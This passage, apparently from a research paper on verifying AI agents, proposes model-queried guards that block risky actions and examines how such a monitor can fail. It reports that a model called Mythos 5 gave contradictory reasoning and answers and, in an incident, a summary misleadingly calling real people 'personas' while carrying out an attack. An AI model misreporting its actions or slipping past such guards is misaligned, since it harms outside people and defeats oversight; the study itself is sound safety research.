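However, the proofs did depend on the stored data and on the guards that read it. The leftover fuel reading was dangerous because a guard could use it, whatever it was called. Webster and colleagues also considered explicit reasons for an agent's decisions crucial for certification. Such reasons serve that purpose only if the beliefs they cite are the ones that selected the action. Mythos 5's summary, reasoning and answers sometimes contradicted one another, and calling them all metaphorical does not settle which one a property should refer to.

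A more practical solution is to replace the single operator B with separate ones for "the store contains f", "the reasoning asserts f", "the model answers yes when asked about f" and "the probe detects f". Each would be as shallow as AJPF's operators, and the harness could use any of them in a guard. For example, before every risky action, the harness could ask a separate copy of the model whether the action would harm anyone outside the task, and block it if the answer is yes. One could then prove that the agent never carries out a risky action for which the copy answered yes, whichever model the agent uses.

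This protection depends on whether the answers are true. Such a guard would usually have stopped Mythos 5 with most of the clarifications in the summary, but would usually have let the attack through without any, because Mythos 5 then tended not to answer that the attack would harm a real person. The summary in the original incident was even more misleading than the ones in the experiment, since it described real people as "personas".
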